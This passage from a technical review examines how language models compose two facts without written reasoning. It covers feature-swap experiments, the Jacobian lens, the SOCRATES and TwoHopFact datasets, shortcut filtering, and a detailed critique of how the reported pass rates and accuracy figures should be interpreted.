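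The 2025 version of this work, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland. 80–92% of the features overlapped in the first two layers, compared with 0–50% in layers 16 to 22. This fits the idea that the model handles the question's wording the same way in both prompts but uses different features for the answers. However, the comparison covered only two prompts and involved no intervention in the model.

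The 2026 version adds interventions on a much larger scale. Birardi and Paulo traced one prompt for each of the fifty US states, then tried to change each state's answer to that of every other state. To change Indiana's answer to Minnesota's, for example, they suppressed features from the Indiana graph and amplified features from the Minnesota graph. They counted a success if the model then produced the first token of Minnesota's capital. They let attention patterns change during these runs, so success was not guaranteed in the way it can be when attention is frozen. They also built three smaller sets of two-hop questions to check that the method was not too closely tailored to state capitals.

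| What the question asks for | Items | Ordered pairs | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 50 | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 10 | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 12 | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a painting | 10 | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

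The random features in the last column matched the labelled ones in number and layer but came from outside the relevant groups. In three of the four sets, they suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. Suppressing an answer is evidently much easier than changing it to a chosen one. Selecting features by their influence in the graph, without regard to their labels, worked for only 4.2% of the state pairs, so the labels clearly capture something the model uses.

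Birardi and Paulo's 72.8% is the share of pairs for which at least one feature swap succeeded. A swap can succeed without involving the state, so the figure does not measure how often Gemma answers state-capital questions by way of the state. They divided the features into three kinds, for the city, the state and the capital, and tried all seven combinations on each pair. Where the standard strength failed, they searched for one that worked. Some combinations amplify features for the new capital directly, which could change the answer even in a model that used only shortcuts. Replacing the city features could do the same, because a shortcut also starts from the city. Only replacing the state features alone isolates the bridge entity, and the 72.8% does not separate that combination from the others.

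The number of pairs also makes the sample look larger than it is, because all 2,450 come from fifty traced prompts, each used in 98 pairs. The failures therefore cluster around particular states. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska hardly ever worked as targets, and Birardi and Paulo think this is because Gemma gives their capitals a low probability even without any intervention. Some of the 27% failure rate may therefore reflect weak knowledge of capitals and have little to do with how the model finds them.

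They could compare their automatic groups with the hand-labelled ones for one target, Texas. The automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the other 49 states, and the hand-labelled groups did so for 38. The subjective grouping that critics of attribution graphs worry about seems not to matter much in this test, though the test is coarse and covers only one hand-labelled graph.

These results make it unlikely that the Dallas trace depended on something peculiar to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A much smaller model from another company has similar groups of features, and changing them usually changes the model's answer to the expected capital. The sharp drop in success from books to paintings suggests that the result may not extend to two-hop questions in general, although Birardi and Paulo cannot tell whether the failures come from their grouping, the graphs or the transcoder. The painting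 questions are also unusual because a painter's name already contains the first name that the question asks for.

A limited search found no study that traced or swapped bridge entities in a random sample of two-hop prompts. The test on the fifty states comes closest because it covers a whole set of bridge entities, not just the famous ones. But it uses only one city per state and one question template.

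### Swapping concepts without a graph

A newer Anthropic technique could make such a study much cheaper. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which accompanies a shorter article, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the Jacobian lens. It works like vocabulary projection, except that it first corrects for the way representations change between layers. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the hidden state h_ℓ affects the final-layer hidden states at the same position and all later ones. They average this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ, and then read a hidden state as

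lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

which is the formula for vocabulary projection with J_ℓ applied first. The tokens that score highest are the ones that the hidden state would, on average, dispose the model to produce now or later in the text. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to mention Texas from whatever the model is doing with Texas in one particular sentence.

The lens also allows a simple intervention. Each token has its own direction in each layer, so researchers can measure how strongly a hidden state points along two of these directions and swap the two values, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. On the Dallas prompt, they could swap "Texas" and "California" without training a transcoder, drawing a graph or grouping features by hand. They also would not have to choose a strength such as −2 or +8, because the swap uses values already present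 in the hidden state. Researchers could apply the same procedure unchanged to thousands of prompts, which they would need to do to support a claim about prevalence.

Like vocabulary projection, the basic lens covers only single tokens, though the paper describes extensions to longer phrases. Its readings are also mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. If the model forms and uses a bridge entity in those layers, the lens could miss it.

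The paper's main finding is that the representations the lens picks out are a small part of what the model computes, and that a model can still make many automatic inferences when researchers suppress these representations, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. Looking up the state that contains Dallas might be automatic or might need the more complex kind of reasoning. So if the lens showed no "Texas" on some prompt, the model might have taken a shortcut, or it might have used Texas in a form the lens does not pick up.

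## Counting correct two-hop answers once shortcuts are removed

Researchers can also study two-hop reasoning without looking inside the model, by asking it many two-hop questions, allowing no written reasoning, and counting the correct answers. This is practical for thousands of prompts, but a correct answer is evidence of composition only if the model had no easier way to reach it. Most of the work therefore goes into finding questions that shortcuts can't answer.

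### The compositionality gap

These counts follow the method Press and colleagues introduced in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023). Their compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly. A model with a gap of zero could always combine two facts it knows. To measure the gap, they built Compositional Celebrities, a dataset of two-hop questions about well-known people, such as "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?"

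So much has been written about celebrities that models know a lot about them, but the same text also creates shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the subject and the answer appear together in a single public corpus for 85.3% of the test queries in Compositional Celebrities, and for 100% of the questions that lead from a person to a country to its capital.

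This makes a correct answer to these questions poor evidence of composition, though it doesn't prove that any model used a shortcut. Shortcuts mostly add correct answers, so the gap Press and colleagues measured is probably smaller than the one they meant to measure.

### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

For its 2025 paper, the team that tested LLaMA-2 on 45,595 prompts built a dataset called SOCRATES (a loose acronym for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"). Its 7,232 two-hop queries cover 17 combinations of relations and four types of bridge entity.

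One example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so many texts mention her and the United States together, and a model could link the two without retrieving 1984. The United States is also a fair guess for any question about a host country.

To deal with the first problem, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion public documents and excluded queries whose subject and answer appeared together. They used public documents because the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their training data. Two names that never appear together in the public documents probably did not appear together often in the training data either.

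The filter is stricter than necessary in one way, since a single shared document would rarely teach a model a firm association. But it may miss pairs that appear together only in a company's private or licensed training text, or in documents that use a person's nickname that the search doesn't cover. It also can't detect an association formed through a third item other than the bridge entity.

The corpus search does not address the second problem, guessing. To reduce guessing, Yang and colleagues chose the relations and facts carefully and removed cases in which a model might have guessed. They also removed cases in which part of a name could reveal the answer. For instance, a model can correctly answer "Berlin" to a question about the Berlin Philharmonic without knowing anything about the orchestra. They did not count answers in which the model wrote out its reasoning when told to answer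 directly.

They then calculated latent composability from the cases that remained:

latent composability = (queries with both single facts and the two-hop answer correct) / (queries with both single facts correct)

The numerator excludes correct two-hop answers when the model got either single hop wrong. This is sensible because such answers are more likely to come from luck or a shortcut than from composition. Latent composability is the complement of the compositionality gap, so a composability of 8% means a gap of 92% when both are measured on the same questions without written reasoning.

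The corpus filter would discard the Dallas prompt because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin, even though the swap experiments give good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas when it answers. The filter removes questions that a model *could* answer by a shortcut, whether or not it does. SOCRATES therefore measures composition for pairs of items that people rarely write about together, and the rate for pairs often mentioned together could be higher or lower.

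### Results for 41 models

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. Two of the strongest at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a latent composability of 8.4% and 7.6%, respectively. This means that when these models knew both facts, they combined them without writing out the intermediate steps less than one time in ten.

GPT-4o usually failed when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, but its score rose to 92.8% when it could write the reasoning out. It evidently understood the questions and could retrieve the facts in the right order. Once it has written "1984", the remaining question is an ordinary one-hop question about that year.

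The scores vary widely by type of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. Either set of results alone would give a misleading picture of how reliably these models compose facts.

Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set that allowed shortcuts, so including such questions can make models seem much better at composing facts than they are. But shortcuts may not explain the whole difference. A subject that appears in the same documents as the answer is often more famous, and a model may retrieve facts about famous subjects more easily. The comparison can't show whether a model skips the bridge entity or finds it more easily because the subject is well known.

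Imperfect filtering affects the low year scores more than the high country scores. We can illustrate this with the earlier formula for prevalence, which corrects for false positives, using invented false-positive rates because nobody has measured the real ones. If a model answers 2% of the queries correctly without composing, despite the filters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 6.7% for years would correspond to a prevalence of 4.8%. At a rate of 5%, the prevalence would be only 1.8%. For countries, even a rate of 20% would leave a prevalence of 78%. So we can be fairly confident that the models compose facts through countries. They rarely do so through years, but we can be much less confident about exactly how often.

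### How the mix of questions sets the average

The overall scores of 8.4% and 7.6% are close to the year scores because almost all the queries have year bridges.

| Type of bridge entity | Queries | Share of dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| The two other types | 91 | 1.3% | not shown | not shown |
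| All queries | 7,232 | 100% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Year and country weighted equally | | | 44.7% | 45.1% |

An overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each type. Ignoring the 91 queries of the other two types, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is roughly

0.964 × 6.7% + 0.023 × 82.6% = 6.5% + 1.9% = 8.4%

This is only approximate, because the true weights depend on how many queries of each type the model knows both facts for, but it shows where the published figure comes from. The same model would score about 45% on a dataset with equal numbers of country and year queries, and about 14% on one with nine year queries for every country query.

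The mix also determines how much each improvement raises the overall score. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered every country query correctly, its overall score would have risen by less than half a point. Doubling its score on years, to only 13.4%, would have raised the overall score by more than six points. The mix affects the ranking of the two models too, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ahead on the full dataset but GPT-4o is slightly ahead under equal weighting.

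The corpus filter probably helps explain why there are so few country queries. Texts that mention a person often also mention things linked to their country, such as its capital, and the filter removes those pairs. Most birth-year pairs survive because the things linked to that year, such as the Olympic host, usually have nothing else to do with the person. If this is right, a stricter search for shortcuts would increase the share of year queries and lower the overall score, even if no model had been using the shortcuts it removed.

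The 45% figure is no closer to a true rate than the 8%. Weighting the question types equally is as arbitrary as weighting them by how many questions survived the filter, because nobody has defined a natural population of two-hop questions from which to take the weights. Measuring how often a model composes facts in ordinary use would require a sample of real requests, most of which don't resemble test questions such as those about the Olympics in an actress's birth year. The scores for each type are more informative than either average.

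### How much the country figure can bear

The country score is much less precise than the year score because it is based on at most 166 queries. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew both facts for all 166, a standard 95% interval for its 82.6% would run from about 76% to 88%. If it knew both facts for only half of them, the interval would run from about 73% to 89%. The corresponding interval for years, with all 6,975 queries, is 6.7% plus or minus 0.6 points. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by only about three queries on countries, which is too few to tell which model is better.

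These intervals also assume that the queries are independent, which they probably aren't. Queries that share a template or pass through the same country are likely to succeed or fail together. For example, a model that knows Japan well will do well on every query that passes through Japan. The intervals are therefore too narrow, though they would have to be many times wider to close the gap between 83% and 7%.

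Queries with a country bridge and queries with a year bridge differ in more than the type of bridge entity. They also differ in their relations and in the kind of lookup the second hop requires. A query with a year bridge has to use the year to look up another fact, and models may store facts about events in a form that makes them easier to find by event than by year. The single-hop check guards against cases where the model can't do this lookup at all, but it does not show that the lookup is equally easy for both groups.

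The first hop may also differ. A model can often infer a person's country from their name. For example, someone called Hiroshi Tanaka is probably Japanese. The model could then retrieve a fact about Japan without recalling anything about this particular person. This would still use a bridge entity, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense used here, but it makes the first hop much easier than retrieving a birth year. It is hard to infer a birth year from a name, and a year that is off by one usually gives a wrong answer. The results don't show how much each of these differences matters.

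### Evidence of the bridge entity

Correct answers alone can't show that a model represented the intermediate country or year, so Yang and colleagues also used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model generate a description of it. They found that models represent the bridge entity more often for query types with higher latent composability. Country bridges, which the best models compose well, appeared more often than year bridges.

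This fits a simple explanation of the scores, which is that the models often never work out the year. If so, at least some failures on year queries begin in the first hop, even though the model completes the same hop correctly when asked directly. However, the result is a correlation across query types, and the method may also be worse at getting a model to state a year, so the model could still represent a year that the method fails to read.

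The pattern makes remaining shortcuts a less likely explanation for the high country scores. If models reached those answers by skipping the country, we would have no particular reason to expect the country to appear more often in their hidden states. But it might appear anyway, as a by-product of reading the person's name. A stronger test would be to replace the country in the hidden state and check whether the answer changes with it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas.

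Yang and colleagues also found cases of latent two-hop reasoning that emerged during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They used checkpoints of OLMo 7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training and released by the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo is especially useful for this because its training data is public, so researchers can check directly whether a subject and an answer ever appeared together. For GPT-4o or Claude, they have to infer this from other people's corpora. The handful of OLMo cases are evidence that the ability can develop this way, but they can't show how many two-hop queries follow the same course.

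### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024, and a limited search found no rerun of SOCRATES on models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies measure two-hop answers without written reasoning, but they use different questions and have weaker protection against shortcuts.

The closest equivalent is probably *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 open models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning switched off. Its real-world questions chain facts from Wikidata, a public database. A chain counts only if the model answers every single-hop question in it correctly, so the score has the same kind of denominator as latent composability. The three models the paper features most (versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) scored 37–64% on two-hop chains and 12% or less on four-hop chains.

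Detkov and colleagues removed any chain whose non-consecutive items have a direct link in Wikidata, and any chain in which a later item appears in the name of an earlier one. They don't describe searching for documents that mention both ends of a chain, which is a much stricter test. One of their examples is the question of what year the director of *Jaws* was born. Wikidata doesn't list a birth year for a film, so the chain passes. But nearly any short biography of Steven Spielberg gives his birth year and mentions *Jaws*, so a model could have learned to associate the film with that year. They also drew their chains from popular entities, for which this kind of overlap is most likely.

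They included a useful control. When they stated the facts in the prompt, with invented names for every entity and 16 decoy chains mixed in, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. The models can therefore follow a two-step question and link two facts without writing, at least when both facts are in front of them. The difficulty lies in doing so with facts from memory. (Having the information in the prompt doesn't always help this much. Given a list of connections in a random network of 50–60 points, the same models could name a point exactly two steps from a starting point only 9–40% of the time.)

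Much smaller models reach similar scores on other questions. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a study of how to teach models new facts, also reports how often three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters combine the facts they already have. They succeeded on 51–54% of 213 chains from MQuAKE, a benchmark that tests whether edits to a model's knowledge carry over to related questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 51% of the time when the prompt was a sentence to complete and 40% when it was a question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters knew nearly every individual fact behind 20 hand-written chains, but answered only 11 to 14 of the composed questions correctly, depending on the model and phrasing. One of these chains runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and the strong association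 between the Eiffel Tower and Paris offers a shortcut to the answer.

Most of the gap between the 8% from SOCRATES and these scores of around 50% must come from differences in the questions, not from improvement in the models. Two of Shi's three models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, also date from 2024, and nobody would expect them to outperform GPT-4o at recalling and combining facts. Yet they answered more than half of the MQuAKE chains correctly. The questions probably differ in some combination of the types of bridge entity, the fame of the subjects and the shortcuts left in.

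Comparing models on the same questions gives better evidence of progress. Accuracy on the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. Many of these questions resemble the year queries that the SOCRATES models failed. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall 43, add it to 1900 and find the winner for 1943. Greenblatt chose the question templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also tried to pair facts that have little to do with each other, but did not search a corpus for shared documents.

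Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% when Greenblatt added filler to the prompt. The filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, contains no information about the question but gives the model more token positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini's accuracy fell to 46%, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 31% to 17%. These lower figures are fairer to compare with SOCRATES. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit under 10%. Even so, Gemini answered nearly half of the questions without filler, so it seems to be doing something that GPT-4 mostly could not.

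In a second experiment, Greenblatt asked models to recall two numbers, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died, and add them. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 86%. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy fell to 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7% for Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 correctly answers almost any single-hop question in Greenblatt's main dataset. Recalling two facts side by side is evidently much easier for these models than using a number they have just worked out to look up another fact.

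*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …* (Subramani, September 2026) informally compared a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison used 24 hand-written prompts, with at least 20 samples per prompt, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens on every sample. Astra was never worse than Sol and was often far better.

One group of prompts adds a hop at a time. In the simplest, the model must count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered it correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. Replacing Belgrade's name with a description of it as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube lowered Astra's accuracy to 70% and Sol's to zero. Astra's accuracy fell to 62% when the Danube was also replaced with the longest river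 through Ulm, and to 20% when Ulm was replaced with Albert Einstein's birthplace. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three.

Since Subramani wrote many of the questions from scratch, Astra is unlikely to have seen them with their answers in training. The post acknowledges that Astra might still skip some of the steps. We also can't estimate how often Astra composes facts from 24 puzzles that one person found interesting. But the results do make it risky to assume that the strongest current models still fail on year queries as 2024 models did.

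Astra may also differ from the SOCRATES models in architecture. The post describes it as a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. If a bridge entity formed too late for an ordinary transformer to use it, the early layers of a looped one could still retrieve facts about it on the next pass. Subramani suggests that this may explain Astra's lead over Sol, but the experiment compares only the two models' answers, so it can't separate the effect of looping from that of their other differences.

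## Measuring recall of the bridge entity across 45,595 prompts

A count of correct answers doesn't show what happened inside the model. In 2024, a year before SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues ran the first large test that looked for both hops in a model's hidden states. They used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, which date from 2023, so their findings about ability are out of date. Their method still matters because its main figures, about 70%, 60% and 40%, are easy to misread as rates of two-hop reasoning.

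### The TwoHopFact dataset

TwoHopFact consists of 45,595 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a two-hop prompt and a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues took the facts from Wikidata and turned them into prompts with handwritten templates. The prompts fall into 52 types of fact composition, such as "mother of song's singer" and "stock exchange of video game's developer". The largest type makes up about 8% of the dataset, so no single type dominates the average the way year questions dominate SOCRATES.

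Yang and colleagues did not require the models to know the facts. All three models completed the one-hop prompt correctly for only 17,231 of the pairs (38%). The study also did not filter out shortcuts, though the same group did so in 2025. Some prompts, such as "The president of Somalia was born in the country of", contain their own answer.

These choices would invalidate a test of accuracy, but the study instead tests for signs of a two-step route, even when another route does more to determine the answer. A prompt can therefore pass every test even if the model used a shortcut or answered wrongly.

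### Testing the first hop by substitution

For the first hop, Yang and colleagues measure how strongly the model recalls Stevie Wonder when it has just read "the singer of 'Superstition'". They take the hidden state x(ℓ) after layer ℓ at the last token of that description, apply vocabulary projection, and look up the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

EntRec(ℓ) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x(ℓ)) W_U)[first token of "Stevie Wonder"]

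This is the entity recall score. It is always negative, and values closer to zero mean stronger recall. It covers only the first token of the bridge entity's name, so it is less informative when the name starts with a common word or first name.

A single score is hard to interpret, so each test compares the original prompt with an altered one. Entity substitution replaces the song with one by another singer, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Thriller' is". Relation substitution keeps the song and changes the relation, as in "The mother of a plagiarist of 'Superstition' is". The original prompt passes if its score for Stevie Wonder is higher than the altered prompt's. If the descriptions made no difference, about half of the prompts would pass.

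Entity substitution is easier to pass for the wrong reason. "Superstition" and "Stevie" often appear together, so the title alone could raise the score even if the model ignored the words "the singer of". Relation substitution controls for this because the title is in both prompts. But some replacement relations are awkward. For countries identified by their capitals, one template produces phrases like "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital", which might well lead the model to recall Croatia anyway.

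Yang and colleagues also checked that the entity recall score is related to recall. They added a comma after the description, where a writer could naturally continue with the singer's name ("the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder"). In most of the middle and late layers of the 7B model, raising the score usually made the name more likely to come next.

### Testing the second hop with a small push

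If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, stronger recall of him should make its response to the two-hop prompt more like its response to the one-hop prompt. Yang and colleagues measure the likeness with a consistency score. If p₂ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, then

CnstScore = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂), where H(Q, P) = −Σ P_i log Q_i

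H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the other. A higher consistency score is meant to indicate that the two distributions are more alike.

The score does not depend on the true answer. If a model wrongly completes "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" with "Mary" and also answers "Mary" to the two-hop prompt, it may still have chained the two hops correctly, but an accuracy test would miss this.

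To test whether recall affects consistency, the researchers push the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises entity recall fastest:

x̂(α) = x + α ∇EntRec(x)

They then run the rest of the model and find out whether the consistency score starts to rise or fall as α increases from zero. By the chain rule, its initial rate of change is

∇CnstScore(x) · ∇EntRec(x)

The prompt passes if this number is positive, meaning the direction that raises recall and the direction that raises consistency are less than 90 degrees apart. The chance rate is again one half, and about half the prompts passed with a randomly initialised copy of the 7B model.

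Unlike the Dallas swap, this intervention is arbitrarily small. The researchers calculate its effect, and the model's answer need not change. Such a small intervention keeps the model close to its ordinary state, but a positive result may reflect an influence too weak to matter.

The consistency score can also rise merely because the two-hop distribution becomes more confident, since cross-entropy depends on how spread out the distributions are as well as on how much they differ. Suppose a one-hop prompt has two possible answers, at 60% and 40%. If the two-hop prompt gives the same probabilities, the score is −0.673. If it gives 65% and 35%, the score is slightly higher, at −0.666, even though the match is worse. A push towards Stevie Wonder that sharpened the output could therefore pass the test without making the two responses more alike.

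This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Yang and colleagues repeated the test using the log probability of the correct answer instead of the consistency score, on the 17,231 pairs for which all three models knew the second fact. The highest pass rates for the three models, in order of size, were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.59, only a little lower than the 0.64, 0.65 and 0.62 found with the consistency score on the same pairs.

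### The peak results

Yang and colleagues ran the tests at every layer and reported the layer with the highest pass rate. Layer numbers start at zero, so the last layers of the three models are 31, 39 and 79.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 0.71 (layer 31) | 0.72 (layer 39) | 0.78 (layer 79) | 0.5 |
| First hop, relation substitution | 0.63 (layer 20) | 0.64 (layer 36) | 0.76 (layer 75) | 0.5 |
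| Second hop | 0.64 (layer 30) | 0.65 (layer 14) | 0.61 (layer 40) | 0.5 |
| Both, with entity substitution | 0.46 (layer 30) | 0.43 (layer 35) | 0.45 (layer 73) | 0.25 |
| Both, with relation substitution | 0.38 (layer 30) | 0.37 (layer 35) | 0.43 (layer 74) | 0.25 |

The pass rates are about 70% for the first hop, 60% for the second hop and 40% for the two together. With 45,595 prompts, sampling error is tiny, and these rates are clearly above chance.

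All three peaks in the first row, however, are in the last layer. A hidden state there at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" cannot influence the answer, because no later layer remains to carry its information to the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote about the second-hop test. Entity recall at the last layer is the log probability the model gives to the first token of "Stevie Wonder" coming right after the description. The peak there shows the model linking the song to the singer, but too late for this particular state to help find his mother.

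Relation substitution peaks earlier, at layers 20, 36 and 75, where the recalled name could still affect the answer. It also controls for simple association with the title. Its pass rates of 0.63, 0.64 and 0.76 are therefore better evidence of a usable first hop, though they are less striking for the two smaller models.

### What "about 40%" counts

Each test counts only the direction of a change, not its size. If replacing "Thriller" with "Superstition" raises the probability of "Stevie" from 0.001% to 0.002%, the prompt passes the first test just as it would if the probability rose to 60%. A prompt passes the second test however slightly the push raises consistency. Because a prompt for which neither hop happens can pass both tests by luck, the joint figure of about 40% does not establish that LLaMA-2 answers that share of the prompts by two-hop reasoning.

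If the two tests were unrelated, the share of prompts that passed both would be the product of their separate pass rates. For the 7B model, using the peaks for entity substitution and the second hop, that is

0.71 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45

The observed joint pass rate is 0.46. Chance for the joint test is 0.25 only if each test is a fair coin toss, and the separate pass rates of 0.71 and 0.64 show that neither is. With those rates, at least 35% of prompts must pass both tests. Beating 0.25 therefore adds very little to the two separate results.

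This comparison is approximate because the joint test uses a single layer, while the two pass rates peak at different layers. The peaks are adjacent for the 7B model, at layers 31 and 30, but 25 and 39 layers apart for the larger models. For those larger models, the products of the peak rates are 0.47 and 0.48, slightly above the observed joint rates of 0.43 and 0.45. Because the peaks are so far apart, these shortfalls don't show that passing one test makes a prompt less likely to pass the other. A proper comparison would multiply the pass rates at the same layer.

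A lack of association also doesn't show that the model never composes the facts. The second test measures what would happen if recall of Stevie Wonder increased, and a model might be able to use him to answer a prompt even where it had barely recalled him. But if some prompts used the whole two-step route and others used none of it, we would expect the same prompts to tend to pass both tests. The joint figure gives little sign of this.

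We can try to convert the 46% into a prevalence with the correction for false positives that Ince and colleagues use, but the result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which nobody has measured. If a quarter of the prompts without two-hop reasoning pass both tests by chance, the prevalence is (0.46 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 28%. If word association lets those prompts pass the first test 71% of the time, and they still pass the second test half the time, the false positive rate is about 36% and the prevalence is about 16%. If they pass both tests at the full rate of 45%, the prevalence is close to zero. None of these figures is worth quoting as an estimate.

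Another result makes the second test harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues compared 9,734 two-hop prompts for which all three models got the one-hop prompt right with 9,734 prompts of the same types for which all three got it wrong. The peak pass rates were 0.62, 0.65 and 0.62 when the models were right and 0.65, 0.65 and 0.61 when they were wrong. The similar rates fit the aim of measuring the use of beliefs whether or not they are true. They could also mean that pushing the hidden state towards any suitable name nudges the output towards a typical answer for that kind of question. The pass rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

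### Variation between types of fact

Pass rates varied widely between types, which the averages don't show. For the first hop, in order of model size, the peak pass rate exceeded 0.8 in 18, 25 and 34 of the 52 types with entity substitution, and in 21, 27 and 38 with relation substitution. Eleven types exceeded 0.8 for every model and both substitutions. For the second hop, the peak exceeded 0.8 in only 10, 7 and 5 types.

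The type "president of anthem's country" did well on both hops. It includes prompts such as "The country with the national anthem 'Azat u ankakh Artsakh' is led by president". Its peaks were 0.97, 0.92 and 1.0 for the first hop with entity substitution, and 0.84, 0.89 and 0.82 for the second hop.

For the two hops together, Yang and colleagues lower the threshold for strong evidence from 0.8 to 0.64 (0.8²). They find strong evidence in 12 of the 52 types (23%) for the 70B model with entity substitution, and in 3 to 9 types (6–17%) for the other five combinations of model and substitution.

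The abstract, including in the published version, reports strong evidence for certain types, with the pathway "used in more than 80% of the prompts". A reader would reasonably take this to mean that more than 80% of those prompts passed both tests, but the threshold in the results section is only 64%. That section highlights "anthem of capital's country" as the type that exceeds the threshold in all six combinations. Its joint peaks are 0.68, 0.82 and 0.66 with entity substitution and 0.74, 0.82 and 0.68 with relation substitution, so it exceeds 80% only for the 13B model.

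The lower threshold makes some sense because two unrelated tests that each succeed 80% of the time would both succeed 64% of the time. For the same reason, a type can qualify without any sign that its two hops work together. The tests also don't justify the word "used", because passing them does not show that the two-step route produced the model's answer.

Some of the variation is noise. Nearly a third of the types have fewer than 100 prompts, and "president of anthem's country" has 38. If the true pass rate for a type of that size were 0.7 at every layer, the standard error at each layer would be about 0.07, and the best of several dozen layers could easily exceed 0.8. The 70B model has 80 layers and the 7B model has 32, so a high score by chance is more likely in the larger model.

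Noise can't explain all of the variation between fact types, though. "Founder of person's undergraduate university" has 1,122 prompts, and its peaks for the second hop were 0.86, 0.81 and 0.82, far above the overall peaks of 0.61 to 0.65. The evidence that fact types differ is more solid than any single percentage for the whole dataset. In the later SOCRATES results, accuracy also varied enormously with the type of bridge entity.

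### Why larger models improved on only one hop

As the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the first-hop peak rose from 0.71 to 0.78 with entity substitution and from 0.63 to 0.76 with relation substitution. The second-hop peak stayed roughly level, at 0.64, 0.65 and 0.61. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger models. A larger model would store more facts and identify the entity in more descriptions, but would be no better at using that entity for the second hop.

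The researchers raise the possibility of a fundamental limitation in the architecture or in pretraining, but three models from one family are limited evidence for that. A pass rate can also stay level while the effect gets stronger, since a large rise in consistency counts the same as a small one. In addition, the researchers ran the two smaller models at full numerical precision and the 70B model at half precision. Rounding errors could flip the sign of very small gradients and pull the pass rate towards 0.5, though it's unclear whether this happened often enough to matter.

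Evidence on how latent reasoning changes with scale was thin at the time. Balesni and colleagues describe the earlier work as mixed and say success may improve with scale. Newer models answer Greenblatt's questions more accurately, which makes a fixed limit on the second hop look unlikely. Research on the internals of newer models also supports this conclusion. Anthropic reports that once "France" appears among the representations its Jacobian lens reads in Claude, the model can use it to recall the capital, currency or continent. This is the kind of second hop that seemed not to improve in LLaMA-2, although Anthropic used different tests and did not measure a pass rate on TwoHopFact.

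### Whether the figures are a lower bound

Yang and colleagues argue that their results might understate the models' ability because each test covers one pathway at one layer and one position, while a model might spread the computation more widely or retrieve the same information in several ways.

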